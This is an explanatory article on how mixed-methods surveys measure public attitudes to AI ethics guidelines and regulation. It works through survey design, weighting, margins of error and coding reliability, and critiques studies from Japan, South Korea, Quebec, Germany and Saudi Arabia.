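# Mixed-Methods Surveys of Public Attitudes toward AI Ethics Guidelines and Regulation, and Their Use in Policy

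## What a mixed-methods survey is and how to read one

A mixed-methods survey collects both countable answers and people's own words, and uses each to interpret the other. The countable answers come from tick-boxes, rating scales and experiments. The words come from written answers, interviews and group discussions. Governments, research institutes and campaigners use such surveys, along with ordinary opinion polls, to learn how people want artificial intelligence (AI) governed. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024), a critique of survey use in AI, notes that US government strategy documents on AI often cite survey results, and that surveys have also influenced British AI policy.

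The studies ask about two sorts of rules. AI ethics guidelines are published principles, such as fairness or transparency, that carry no legal penalty by themselves. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, adopted one such set, the AI Principles, in 2019. Regulation means binding rules that a public authority can enforce. The European Union's AI Act, for example, bans certain uses of AI, and authorities can fine a company that breaks those bans up to 35 million euros or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Survey respondents may not distinguish between the two, so someone who says that AI "needs rules" could mean either.

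### One question, asked three ways

The simplest way to ask people whether AI should be regulated is to give them a fixed set of answers. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey experiment, had respondents rate how far they agreed that "AI requires regulation", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Other pollsters offer a choice of positions. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (2026), a survey of American adults from June and July 2026, 68% said that the government had done too little to regulate AI, 22% said about the right amount and 8% too much. Such figures can be compared between groups. For example, 80% of Democrats said "too little", compared with 58% of Republicans. But the figures don't show what the 68% would like the government to do. Some may want safety tests for the largest models, others may want a ban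 on fake videos, and a few may just distrust technology companies.

A free-text question lets respondents choose what to mention. When Slingshot Strategies, a political consultancy, had Americans describe their views of AI in their own words for its *FOCUS POLL*, lack of regulation was among the most common worries, along with job loss and the erosion of truth through misinformation and deepfakes. A worry that people raise unprompted has probably crossed their minds before, which a ticked box cannot show. Omissions are harder to interpret, because a respondent who writes only about losing her job may want regulation just as much as someone who mentions it. The consultancy also promotes the format as having the depth of a focus group and the statistical strength of a poll, which is a good reason to check how it sorted the answers before relying on its percentages.

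Group discussion brings out the reasons for people's views. *Understanding Public Judgements on Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Frost, Aquino and colleagues, 2025) reports on eight online discussions held with 47 Australians in June 2022. The discussions were about AI in medicine rather than regulation as such, but participants still raised the issue of control. One listed patients whose cultures an algorithm might ignore, and wanted such matters settled "before we let it run away from us". The moderators asked people to tick a level of support for AI, explain why they had picked "somewhat" over "strongly", and say whether they wished to change their answer after hearing the others. By the end, people had moved towards "somewhat support" from both sides, which could reflect persuasion or politeness. A group of 47 people, 89% of them with a university degree, also cannot represent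 Australia as a whole. A deliberative poll, such as the one on Colorado's AI law, tries to address this by surveying a larger sample before and after balanced briefing and small-group discussion.

### The three standard designs

The *Practical Guide to Achieve Rigor and Data Integration in Mixed Methods Research* describes three basic designs. The designs differ mainly in which kind of evidence researchers collect first, and that order affects what they can learn.

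In a convergent design, researchers collect both kinds of data together and compare them. Lewis, Groarke and colleagues (2025), in *Public Awareness of and Attitudes Toward the Use of AI in Pathology*, asked 1,518 UK adults 30 closed questions and two open ones about AI that helps to diagnose cancer from tissue samples. About 97% supported a diagnosis by a pathologist with AI assistance, while 60% did not support a diagnosis by AI alone. Only 23% described themselves as somewhat or moderately aware that such tools were in development. The first open question drew 1,472 written answers, in which the researchers found three themes: keeping the public informed, keeping a human in charge of decisions, and producing stronger evidence that the tools work. So the 97% support was conditional. The wording of the open questions probably helped to produce those conditions. Each question told respondents,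 including those who wanted no AI in pathology at all, that AI could improve cancer diagnosis, and then asked what would help them or others to support it.

An explanatory sequential design starts with a survey and then uses discussion to explain the results. The Australian groups followed a national survey by Frost and colleagues, in which older people were less likely to support the development of medical AI and people with computing experience were more likely to. The researchers recruited new participants into groups based on these differences: three groups aged over 45, three aged 45 or under, and two of people with programming or computer science experience, whom they kept separate so that they would not dominate the discussion. Another study, *Assessing Clinicians’ Legal Concerns and the Need for a Regulatory Framework*, used this design to examine regulation. Its researchers surveyed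 health workers in Saudi Arabia about liability and trust, then took the subject to a panel of legal, clinical and policy experts. Such a panel can say what a survey figure may mean for a law, but it is less able to explain what respondents meant by their answers.

The exploratory sequential design reverses this order, with interviews first and the questionnaire second. For *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) used ten patient interviews and a review of earlier research to develop a 26-item questionnaire, which 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries then answered. This design gives patients some say in what the questionnaire covers, though ten interviews can hardly anticipate the concerns of patients in 43 countries. For *Development and validation of the Oxford Attitudes to Artificial Intelligence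 in Medicine Scale*, Kantor, Morrison and colleagues (2026) similarly used open-ended surveys, a literature review and expert panels to generate candidate questions for a standard scale.

Most research on public attitudes to AI uses none of these designs. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 publications from 2011 to 2025. Nearly 60% relied on surveys, another 12.4% on survey experiments, and 8.4% on interviews.

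### Integration

A study is mixed-methods in a useful sense only if the researchers integrate its quantitative and qualitative evidence, which means comparing and combining the two. Putting a percentage and some quotations in the same report is not enough. Integration can happen early, as when researchers use survey results to choose whom to interview, or late, when they interpret all the evidence together.

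A common tool for the late stage is the joint display, a table that puts each statistic beside the relevant quotations, with a column interpreting the two together. *Navigating Integration in Mixed-Methods*, a guide for nursing researchers, lists three possible outcomes: the quotations may confirm the statistic, expand on it by showing another side of the issue, or contradict it (discordance). The table below pairs British figures from Lewis and colleagues with Australian remarks from Frost and colleagues, and adds two rows from the Australian groups alone. A joint display normally takes both columns from one project, so the cross-country rows illustrate the format and are not a finding.

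| Countable answer | What people said | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 60% do not support a cancer diagnosis by AI alone (Lewis and colleagues) | "I don't want that decision made by a machine" (Frost and colleagues) | Confirmation |
| 97% support a diagnosis by a pathologist with AI assistance (Lewis and colleagues) | "it's still so important to have that human interaction", because a doctor may notice what a patient leaves out (Frost and colleagues) | Expansion: a reason for wanting the human |
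| A participant ticks "somewhat support" (Frost and colleagues) | "I would have honestly probably said strongly support", but it depends on the use and on privacy | Expansion: the milder answer records a condition, not lukewarm feeling |
| A participant ticks "strongly support" (Frost and colleagues) | "I thought the question was, like, very general"; some uses would be less comfortable | Discordance: the strongest answer hides reservations |

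The last two rows are the most useful. One of these Australians scored as more supportive of AI than the other, but in conversation they expressed nearly the same view. Their scores differ because they dealt with a vague question in different ways. A summary such as "most participants support AI, and the quotations are positive" would miss this. *Applying mixed methods to pilot feasibility studies to inform intervention trials* warns researchers against using joint displays only to check whether the two kinds of evidence agree.

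### Who answers

A probability sample is one in which each member of the population has a known chance of selection. An opt-in panel is a pool of people who signed up to take online surveys, from which a company draws samples to match the population. The Annenberg Public Policy Center uses a panel recruited by probability sampling. The British government's tracker of attitudes to data and AI drew its 2022 and 2023 respondents from an opt-in panel and gave them PayPal payments or Amazon vouchers, according to *Post-Pandemic Surges in Public Trust in the United Kingdom*, which analyses those waves. The pathology survey recruited through Prolific, a similar platform, and matched its sample to the population on age, gender and ethnicity.

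This matching helps only with the traits that the company matches on. A 70-year-old who does online surveys for vouchers is probably more at ease with computers than most people of 70, which matters in a study of AI. This is an example of self-selection, in which people decide for themselves whether to take part, and those who do may differ from the public. Opt-in panels also attract some bogus answers. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a guide to AI opinion research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, cites work by the Pew Research Center in which 4 to 7% of respondents from opt-in sources gave bogus answers that were systematically skewed towards positive responses. Bogus answers at that rate could account for most of a finding of 8%, though they would hardly alter a finding of 68%.

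Pollsters also weight their results, which means counting some answers more than others so that the sample matches the population. Suppose people under 30 make up 20% of a country but only 100 of 1,000 respondents. The pollster counts each younger respondent twice and each older respondent as eight-ninths of a person, which raises the younger group's share of the sample from 10% to 20%.

### The margin of error, and what weighting does to it

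Even a perfect random sample differs from the population by chance. The margin of error is the range within which chance in sampling alone would usually leave a percentage. At the customary 95% level, meaning that about 95 of 100 repeated samples would give a range containing the true figure, the formula is

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n)

where p is the proportion giving an answer and n the number of respondents. The margin is widest when p is one half. For n = 1,000 and p = 0.5, p(1−p) is 0.25, and dividing by 1,000 gives 0.00025. The square root of that is about 0.0158, and 1.96 times 0.0158 is 0.031, or 3.1 percentage points. Because n sits under a square root, halving the margin takes four times as many people.

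The formula assumes that every answer counts equally. Weighting makes some answers count more than others, which makes the result less precise. Statisticians express this loss of precision as an effective sample size, the size of the simple random sample that would be as precise as the weighted one. A standard approximation is to square the sum of the weights and divide by the sum of the squared weights. In the example with the under-30s, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 1,111, so the effective sample size is 1,000,000 ÷ 1,111, or about 900 people. The margin of error grows from 3.1 to 3.3 points.

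Real surveys often lose more precision than this. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,320 people and reports a design effect of 1.67, the factor by which weighting and the rest of the sample design inflate the variance. Its effective sample is therefore about 790 (1,320 divided by 1.67), and its published margin of error is 3.48 points, compared with 2.7 under the simple formula. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, polled 1,007 likely American voters for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) and reports a margin of 4.2 points, compared with 3.1 under the formula. A random sample of about 540 people would have the same margin.

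Margins of error are wider for smaller groups. The Annenberg survey includes 157 political independents, 61% of whom said the government had done too little. If the design effect is the same for them as for the whole sample, the margin on that 61% is about 10 points either way. Changes over time also have margins of error. The share of all respondents saying "too little" rose from 65% in February and March to 68% in the summer, but the 95% range for the change runs from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 7, so the share among the wider public may not have risen. Opposition to new data centres nearby rose by 12 points over the same months, far more than chance would explain.

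The margin of error doesn't account for badly worded questions or people who refuse to take part. It is even less reliable for an opt-in panel, because the formula assumes random sampling, which these panels don't use.

### Turning words into themes

Researchers need to code written answers and transcripts, which means sorting them into themes by stated rules. A rule might be to mark an answer "regulation" if the writer calls for a law, a regulator or government limits, but not if the writer only says that companies should behave better. Two people applying such a rule will sometimes disagree, so researchers have both code the same answers independently and then compare the results to see how often they differ.

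The plain percentage of matching decisions flatters them, because two coders who both mark "no" most of the time will often match by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa measures how far coders' agreement exceeds chance, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If two coders each mark 25 of 100 answers as "regulation" and agree on 90 of the 100, chance alone would produce agreement on 62.5% (0.25 × 0.25 plus 0.75 × 0.75), so kappa is (0.90 − 0.625) ÷ (1 − 0.625), or 0.73. If the theme is rarer and each coder marks only 10 answers, the same 90% agreement gives a kappa of 0.44, because chance would produce 82%. Conventions vary, but many researchers want a kappa of at least 0.6 or 0.7 before they trust the counts. When coders fall short, they usually rewrite the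 rules and start again.

Many good studies skip this check. Frost et al. and Lewis et al. each had one researcher do the coding. They followed the psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, who treat a theme as one person's interpretation, which colleagues then challenge. On this view, there is no fixed answer for a second coder to match. This approach seems reasonable for discovering which reasons people have, but it is a poor basis for saying that a given share of the public holds them.

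### When the answers mislead

Some respondents agree with whatever statement they are given, a tendency survey researchers call acquiescence. Statements such as "AI requires regulation" invite it, but people also agree with statements that point the other way. In a survey reported in *Seven deadly sins in artificial intelligence for digital medicine*, about 81% of respondents agreed, wholly or in part, that excessive regulation might hold back new ideas, though much of that agreement comes from the word "excessive". The remedy for acquiescence is to reverse the statement. Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, cite a multi-country survey from 2022 in which 71% *disagreed* that "AI regulation is not needed". Acquiescence would have lowered that figure, so it cannot explain the support for regulation recorded there. Other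 effects of wording are harder to cancel out, as rival polls on California's Senate Bill 1047 showed.

Other respondents form an opinion on the spot. In 2022 the polling company Ipsos asked about a politician it had invented, and 12% claimed to know at least a fair amount about the candidate. Offering "don't know" as an answer lets people avoid making up an opinion. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked in early 2026 whether the federal government or the states should lead on regulating AI, 33% were not sure. Asking the same people twice also helps show whether their opinions are settled. Over four months, individuals' answers to four of the Annenberg questions, none of them about regulation, correlated at between 0.55 and 0.66, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one. People were clearly not answering at random, though many had changed their answers.

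The remaining problem is that respondents can sincerely support an AI law that matters little to them. Ticking "support" commits them to nothing, and the law may never affect how they vote. Dreksler and colleagues point to a similar gap in research on autonomous systems, where people were less willing to use the technology than to support policies permitting it. To gauge how much AI matters to respondents, researchers can check whether they mention it in free-text answers, have them rank it against other issues, or make them choose between packages of rules, as in a conjoint experiment.

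### The size of the field

The fullest inventory of such research is the AI Survey Hub for Attitudes and Research Exchange (AI SHARE), which a team at Purdue University built with colleagues elsewhere. Dreksler and colleagues report that the database holds about 1,800 English-language questions (1,872 in the first version) from 218 studies between 2014 and 2023. Of those studies, 189 surveyed the public, and the rest surveyed groups such as experts or workers in one industry.

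There are many studies, but their methods are often weak. Of the 112 studies with information on sampling, 43% recruited people online without quotas or adjustments, 39% used some quotas or adjustments, and only 18% used probability samples. Just 11% of questions offered a "don't know" option. About 88% of questions asked what people think or believe about AI, 7% asked about behaviour, and 4% asked about feelings. Roughly three-quarters of the questions were put only to people in the Global North. Only 17% of publications supplied their raw data, so outsiders cannot rerun most of the analyses.

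The Centre for the Governance of AI's guide draws on this database, but its account of public opinion rests on a separate, self-described non-systematic review of mostly American and European surveys. Much of its advice to readers is to look beyond the headline and check the exact question, the date, the sample, the funder and every answer category. Its best example is a British survey in which the largest group, 43%, thought AI's risks and benefits were equal, while 28% said it had more risks than benefits and 14% said the opposite. A headline saying only that pessimists outnumbered optimists two to one would leave out that largest group.

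AI SHARE is also becoming dated, since over half of its surveys are from 2022 and 2023 and its coverage ends just as ChatGPT and its rivals were becoming familiar. Daniel Schiff, one of its developers, still lists it as under development. Collections such as Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cover later years. Its chapter on public opinion brings together several large surveys from 2024 to 2026, including those by Ipsos, Pew, and the University of Melbourne with the accounting firm KPMG.

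## Japan, South Korea and Quebec: asking the public about the principles in ethics guidelines

Ethics guidelines use terms such as "accountability" and "human control", which few people apply to software in daily life. Almost everyone would say yes if asked in the abstract whether AI should be accountable. To get a more useful answer, researchers have to ask about each principle in a situation that respondents can picture, and the situation they choose affects the result.

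### Japan: eight themes and four scenarios

In *Octagon measurement* (2022), Yuko Ikkatai, Tilman Hartwig and colleagues took eight themes from a Harvard review of 36 sets of AI guidelines: privacy, accountability, safety and security, transparency (including whether a system's decisions can be explained), fairness, human control, the professional responsibility of the people who build AI, and the promotion of human values. According to Kanazawa University's Japanese announcement of the results, *AI 技術に対する社会の態度を「オクタゴン測定」で数値化* (2022), a web survey company questioned 1,029 people in Japan, aged from their twenties to their sixties, between 10 and 14 September 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT was released.

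Respondents considered four uses of AI: imitating a singer, recommending products to shoppers, controlling weapons and preventing crime. In each scenario, a computer scientist described the benefits of the work and the worries about it, then asked whether to continue. Respondents then scored the scenario on each of the eight themes. A score of 1 meant things were fine as they are, and scores from 2 to 5 meant the work needed slightly, considerably, very much or extremely more care.

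Hartwig and Ikkatai, who used the same four topics in a sister survey, describe the dilemma in the weapons scenario. AI weapons could spare soldiers' lives, but they could also make killing easier and leave nobody clearly liable for a malfunction. The table illustrates what each theme means in this scenario, in wording that does not come from the questionnaire.

| Theme | What it asks about AI weapons |
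|---|---|
| Privacy | Whose personal data does the weapon use? |
| Accountability | Who answers for it if the weapon kills the wrong person? |
| Safety and security | Could an enemy break into the system? |
| Transparency and explainability | Can anyone find out why it fired? |
| Fairness and non-discrimination | Does it mistake some groups for enemies more often than others? |
| Human control | Does a person approve each strike? |
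| Professional responsibility | What do the scientists who build it owe to everyone else? |
| Promotion of human values | Does building it serve humanity at all? |

A respondent who saw no privacy problem but wanted a person to approve every strike might give 1 for privacy and 5 for human control. Plotting the eight scores on eight axes produces the octagon.

In the weapons scenario, scores were high on every theme except privacy, which makes sense because the scenario is about killing and hardly involves personal data. This suggests that respondents were not just giving every theme the same score. Older people were more negative in all four scenarios. Women, and people who knew more about AI, were more negative only on some themes or in some scenarios.

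The scale itself favors high scores. Four of the five answers mean that more care is needed and none means that less is, so someone who thinks AI research is already too restricted can only choose "fine as it is". Respondents also had to judge whether the work needed more care "than now", often without knowing what precautions existed. In the University of Tokyo's *Measuring trust in AI* (2022), Hartwig admitted that many AI topics "require significant explanation, more so than we realized".

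The sister survey, also from September 2020, asked 1,108 people in Japan and 1,063 in the United States directly whether they agreed with the research, which the theme scores do not show. On a scale from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree), the Japanese average was 4.84 for weapons, 4.10 for crime prediction, 4.08 for the singer and 3.85 for shopping. Americans averaged 3.92 for weapons, slightly on the side of approval, and objected most to crime prediction, at 4.31. The strong opposition to AI weapons was therefore found in Japan and may not hold elsewhere.

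Hartwig and Ikkatai describe the differences between the countries as not statistically significant, but they compared them with the spread of individual answers when they should have used the uncertainty of the averages. With over 1,000 people in each country, sampling error would rarely shift the difference between two averages by more than 0.25 points, even if the answers were as spread out as a seven-point scale allows. The gap on weapons is 0.92 points. Differences in who joins each country's survey panel could explain part of that gap, but probably not most of it.

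Japanese respondents were more negative than Americans about crime prediction on all 12 follow-up items, which covered matters such as fairness, tradition and the adequacy of the law, but they were slightly less opposed to the research itself. Strong concern about principles therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people want the work to stop. The team later added German respondents. Kavli IPMU (2022), one of the institutes behind the work, reported that Japanese people tended to be more concerned about AI for fighting crime, and Germans and Americans about the ethical and social side of AI in entertainment.

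### South Korea: 17 principles, rated and then prioritised

*Advancing artificial intelligence ethics in health and genomics* (Lee, Yoo and Kim, 2025) reports the results of the South Korean survey, which was meant to inform research ethics guidelines for medical AI. The survey company Nielsen Korea emailed 2,824 members of its web panel, and 1,002 people completed the questionnaire between 10 and 20 January 2023, about six weeks after ChatGPT's release. About 78% had a college degree, a skew that the authors acknowledge is common in web panels. The questionnaire included some free-response items, but the published results are numerical, so this is not a mixed-methods study in a useful sense.

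The researchers drew up 17 principles, mainly from guidelines by the World Health Organization (WHO) and UNESCO, the United Nations' education, science and culture agency. Respondents rated the importance of each from 1 to 10, and the researchers converted the ratings to a 100-point scale. Privacy had the highest average score, 83.9, just ahead of safety and security at 83.7. Accessibility scored 78.1 and inclusiveness 76.6, which the authors single out as low. Lee and colleagues sometimes print these averages with percent signs, but they are scores out of 100, not percentages of respondents.

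Respondents also chose priorities for five uses of medical AI, such as diagnosis and health advice. Lee and colleagues give totals of 71.0% for safety, 62.7% for reliability, 58.8% for privacy and 39.1% for human oversight, compared with 9.4% for eliminating discrimination and 7.0% for inclusivity. The 71.0% for safety is the sum of its shares for the five uses (16.1, 14.1, 15.4, 13.6 and 11.8), so it appears to be a total out of 500, not a share of respondents. On that reading, safety received on average about 14% of the choices for each use and inclusivity 1.4%, where an even split among 17 principles would give each about 6%. Respondents still chose safety about ten times as often as inclusivity, although the two were only seven points apart in the ratings.

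The survey's figures on public worries have a similar problem. Most respondents (84.5%) expected medical AI to have a positive impact over the next five years, and 3.1% expected a negative one. The most common worries were disclosure of personal information (54.0%), harm from AI errors (52.0%) and unclear legal responsibility (42.2%). The abstract presents these as concerns of the public, but the results section attributes them to the 3.1% who expected harm, or about 31 people. The abstract is probably right, because no whole number of people out of 31 comes to 54.0%.

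Lee and colleagues recommended prioritising privacy and data security, revising guidelines regularly as public views change, and expanding ethics education. But they followed public views selectively. They treated the high score for privacy as guidance for policy, but the low priority of inclusivity and non-discrimination as an imbalance for education to correct. Similarly, only 18.7% of respondents named students as a priority group for ethics education, compared with 70.7% for developers, yet they concluded that young people need more of it. They may well be right, since a majority can easily undervalue protections that mostly benefit minorities. But the recommendation then rests on their own ethical judgement, and the survey mainly shows how many people they would have to persuade.

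### Quebec: 21 people with room to explain

*Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Population Health and the Public's Role* (Couture, Roy and colleagues, 2023), the Quebec study, does combine methods. It put rating scales and open questions to 11 citizens and 10 experts about AI in population health, which includes uses such as predicting disease outbreaks. The paper dates the fieldwork to March and April 2022 in one place and to 2021 in another, both before ChatGPT was released. The researchers recruited the citizens through social media and academic mailing lists, and 17 of the 21 participants had at least a bachelor's degree.

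On the scales, 17 participants agreed that AI is beneficial for the health of populations, and agreement was even stronger that it raises significant societal issues. All but one agreed that citizens must be involved in governing it, but their written answers differed on what involvement should mean. Some wanted citizens to receive clear information, which a government could provide on a website. Others wanted consultation through focus groups or ethics committees, and the most demanding wanted citizens to share in decisions or help design the systems.

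The open answers about AI's societal challenges fell into four themes: general doubts about whether algorithms can replace human judgement, social justice, changes to the health sector, and patients' privacy and autonomy. Some participants mentioned AI's energy use, and one mentioned disinformation. Neither appeared among the concerns in the Korean results. Nobody in Quebec raised legal liability for AI's medical errors, which 42.2% of Korean respondents selected as a worry. The two samples are too different to compare directly, but a list can prompt worries that people would not volunteer. *Ever heard of ethical AI?* (2022), a study of the German population, examines whether ethical issues come to mind at all, and reports only limited earlier evidence on the question.

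Couture and colleagues report the 21 participants as a single group, so readers cannot tell where citizens and experts disagreed. This matters most for the question of whose views should count. Eight participants thought citizens' views less important than those of population health specialists, 13 thought them equally important, and nobody thought them more important. The published totals do not show whether the eight were mostly experts favoring their own profession or mostly citizens deferring to people they thought better informed.

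### Making people choose

Developers often have to compromise on one principle to satisfy another, and asking people to rate each principle separately doesn't show which one they would give up. To check whether a hiring program discriminates, for example, a company needs data on applicants' ethnicity, which intrudes on their privacy.

An Australian survey shows how much the form of the question matters. In *The Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care and Social Services*, Isbanner, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues (2022) found that people rated every ethical and social feature of these AI systems as important, and accuracy as the most important. But when asked whether they valued quicker, more convenient and more accurate services over more human contact and discretion, four in five preferred human contact and discretion. Most people would apparently give up some accuracy for these,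 even though accuracy was rated highest.

Kieslich, Keller and Starke (2021), in *AI-Ethics by Design*, went further with a conjoint experiment about AI that detects tax fraud. Other researchers have used the same technique to compare regulatory designs. The German institute forsa surveyed 1,204 members of its online panel between 16 and 25 March 2021, again before ChatGPT. Each respondent rated eight systems from 1 to 7, each described on a card with a tick or a cross for each of seven features. The researchers gave every feature a concrete meaning. Accountability, for instance, meant that the tax authority bears full responsibility for any damage from false accusations. Machine autonomy meant no human supervision, which some people might prefer if they suspect officials of bias.

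For each respondent, the researchers estimated how many points a tick added to the rating. On average, accountability added 0.80, fairness, privacy and security 0.66 each, accuracy 0.64, explainability 0.57 and machine autonomy 0.32. Out of the total of 4.31, accountability made up about 19% of the overall importance, fairness 15% and explainability 13%. The researchers concluded that Germans largely found the principles equally important.

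That average combines five distinct groups. The largest, 31% of the sample, gave the card that satisfied all seven features an average rating of 6.34 and no other card more than 2.28. Someone who accepts only a perfect system gets the same result in the calculation as someone who weighs all seven features equally, even though the first person refuses to make any trade-off. Another 24% of the sample hardly cared which features a system had. The other three groups were people who put privacy, security and accountability first (15%), people who emphasised fairness and accuracy (15%), and people who mainly objected to machines working without supervision (14%). The researchers had excluded 104 people who gave all eight cards the same rating. Counting them as indifferent would raise the indifferent group from 24% to about 31% and make it the largest.

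Respondents in the German study rated systems one at a time, so they never had to choose between them. Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, asked 829 people from online panels in the United States, China, Germany and Australia to make such choices. Each person chose 11 times between two AI systems, each of which displayed four of 11 principles. Privacy, fairness and transparency ranked highest, and sustainability and solidarity ranked lowest.

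These preferences were weak, however. The researchers used a standard model in which the probability of choosing system A over system B is

P(A) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(V_A − V_B))

where e is about 2.718 and V is the sum of the values of a system's principles. The model sets solidarity's value at 0, and the estimate for privacy is 0.226. Suppose two systems are identical except that one offers privacy and the other solidarity. The formula gives 1 ÷ (1 + e^−0.226), so 56% of people would choose privacy, which is not much better than a coin toss. Between privacy and transparency, the split would be 52 to 48.

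The weak average again comes from mixing very different people. In one group, 13% of the sample, privacy had a value of 1.57, so 83% of them would choose it over solidarity. Another 8% cared most about avoiding harm, and 32% gave moderate weight to nearly everything. The remaining 47%, whom Carroll and colleagues call "ethically disengaged", slightly preferred responsibility but otherwise chose almost without regard to the principles. They suggest that this group trusts institutions to oversee AI, and they cite it in support of regulation. But they did not measure trust in institutions, and people who were bored or confused by the short descriptions would have produced much the same pattern.

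The order of the principles also depends on what the AI is for. Avoiding harm mattered more to people who imagined medical AI, while fairness came first for those who imagined applying for a bank loan. Accountability ranked first in the German tax study, where it meant paying for wrongful accusations, but its closest equivalent, responsibility, ranked only sixth in Carroll and colleagues' study. A single national ranking of AI principles would therefore be of little use to guideline writers. The Japanese team was right to ask about particular uses, but a forced choice would have strengthened its method.

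### Whether any guideline changed

Only the Korean survey contributed directly to a guideline. The Korean National Institutes of Health published its *Research Ethics Guidelines for AI Researchers in Healthcare* in August 2023, seven months after the fieldwork, and Lee and colleagues state that their findings contributed to it. *Developing a Framework for Self-regulatory Governance in Healthcare AI Research* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reports that the drafters drew on surveys of the public and of experts, literature reviews, consultations with several disciplines and a public hearing.

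The guidelines' six principles came from a WHO report and don't follow the public's priorities closely. One principle covers inclusivity and equity, and another covers responsiveness and sustainability, subjects that respondents ranked near the bottom. Privacy, which respondents rated highest, has no separate heading, although the guidelines include questions for researchers about anonymisation and possible data breaches. The survey may have influenced such details, but neither team identifies a principle that the drafters added, dropped or reordered because of it. The survey was also unlikely to reveal a principle that the WHO had missed, because the survey's list came largely from the WHO and UNESCO.

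The other researchers had no similar opportunity. Ikkatai's team hoped that developers and regulators would use its scores to gauge how the public might receive a technology. The Quebec team wanted to build a digital app for involving citizens, but its panel was lukewarm, especially about whether an app could measure public attitudes rigorously. Kieslich and colleagues argued that the demand for accountability supported a clear legal framework, and pointed to the AI law the European Commission had just proposed. None of them reports that their findings changed a guideline or law.

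## Small questionnaires with interviews or written answers: the typical academic study

Many academics who study attitudes to AI cannot afford a national panel, so they write an online questionnaire, share it through their own networks and interview a few people nearby. *Between Trust and Risk* (Mallouhy, 2026), published in the journal *Informatics* in June, describes a study of this kind from Al Yamamah University in Saudi Arabia.

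The questionnaire had 22 questions in English and Arabic, including several open-ended ones. Mallouhy shared it on LinkedIn, Instagram and Facebook and in personal and professional WhatsApp groups, and 115 people completed it. Three-quarters lived in the Middle East or Arab countries, 79% had at least a bachelor's degree, and 34% were teachers or students. Mallouhy also held 14 face-to-face interview sessions of 20 to 30 minutes, some with one person and others with small groups, such as a family or a pair of engineering professors. At least five of the sessions involved university staff or students.

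### Trust, worries and regulation

When Mallouhy asked in which area people trusted AI most, 48% said education, 15% entertainment, 7% healthcare and 2% finance, while 15% said they did not trust AI. The many teachers and students in the sample raised the figure for education, because 62% of them chose it, compared with about 41% of everyone else. Mallouhy concludes that healthcare and finance attract much less trust. But the question recorded only each person's first choice, so someone who trusts AI almost as much in healthcare as in education would count only towards education.

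In the interviews, a student said "I wouldn't trust AI with medicine", and another interviewee ruled out "anything related to banks". Both plainly distrust AI in those areas, although Mallouhy had prompted them by asking whether there was anything they would never trust AI to do.

Mallouhy asked about worries twice, first with a list to tick and, five questions later, by inviting respondents to describe their biggest fear.

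| Worry | Ticked on the list (several allowed) | Biggest fear, in own words (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Overreliance, loss of critical thinking | 54% | 29% |
| Privacy | 49% | 8% (with security) |
| Job loss | 47% | 33% |
| Misinformation | 43% | 11% (with bias) |
| Loss of control, AI takeover | 1% (not on the list) | 17% |

The list of worries had no box for losing control of AI, and only one respondent mentioned it there. Mallouhy infers that everyday harms are far more salient to people than science-fiction catastrophes. Yet about 17% of the written fears were about an AI takeover or systems out of control. Privacy fell from second on the list to near the bottom of the written fears. Some drop was to be expected, because respondents could tick several worries but had only one biggest fear. That cannot explain why loss of control rose, and the most likely reason is the missing box.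 Mallouhy describes the two sets of answers as strongly aligned, but this overlooks their disagreement over loss of control, which is the most informative one in the data.

Of the respondents, 62% supported stronger regulation "absolutely" and another 24% "only in certain areas", while 6% said no and 8% were unsure. Mallouhy adds the first two figures to get 86%, and concludes that people see governance as a precondition for adopting AI, not a barrier to innovation. But the only "no" option gave a reason, that regulation may slow innovation, so anyone who opposed it for other reasons had no suitable answer. "Stronger" also means different things to people who live under different laws.

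The interview results contain little about which rules people want. The two clearest remarks come from one technical adviser, who told AI's developers that for every new step they should "take three steps in control", and said that AI "just needs clear rules and accountability". This adviser accounts for five of the 16 quotations in the results. Seven of the 14 sessions are not quoted at all, so readers cannot judge how many interviewees agreed.

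Mallouhy used a convergent design, reporting the survey and interviews separately and combining them only in the discussion. The discussion nearly always presents the interviews as confirming the survey percentages. A joint display, which puts both sets of results side by side, would probably have revealed the mismatch over loss of control.

### What 115 volunteers can show

Mallouhy gives no margin of error. For a random sample of 115, the margin would be 1.96 × √(0.25/115), or about 9.1 percentage points, for a figure near 50%. It would be about 6 points for the 86% who favoured some form of stronger regulation.

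The margins of error are much wider for age groups. Of the 36 respondents aged 35 to 44, 78% answered "Yes, absolutely", compared with only 46% of the 28 aged 18 to 24. Even in a random sample, those figures would have margins of roughly 14 and 18 points. Mallouhy nevertheless reports that support is similar across ages, because a statistical test found no significant association. With groups this small, such a test can easily miss a large difference, so the result is weak evidence that the age groups agree.

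The formula also doesn't account for recruitment, which is the bigger problem. Suppose 1,000 people see the link, and 600 of them want stronger regulation. If 20% of those 600 respond but only 5% of the other 400 do, the researcher gets 120 supporters and 20 others. The survey then shows 86% support in a population where the true figure is 60%. With 100 times as many people, the formula's margin would shrink to a tenth, but the result would still be 86%. Nobody knows whether response rates differed this much in Mallouhy's study, because the number of people who saw the link and ignored it is unknown. Mallouhy hoped that posting the link widely would make the sample more representative. It probably made the sample more varied, but the respondents still came largely through one researcher's contacts.

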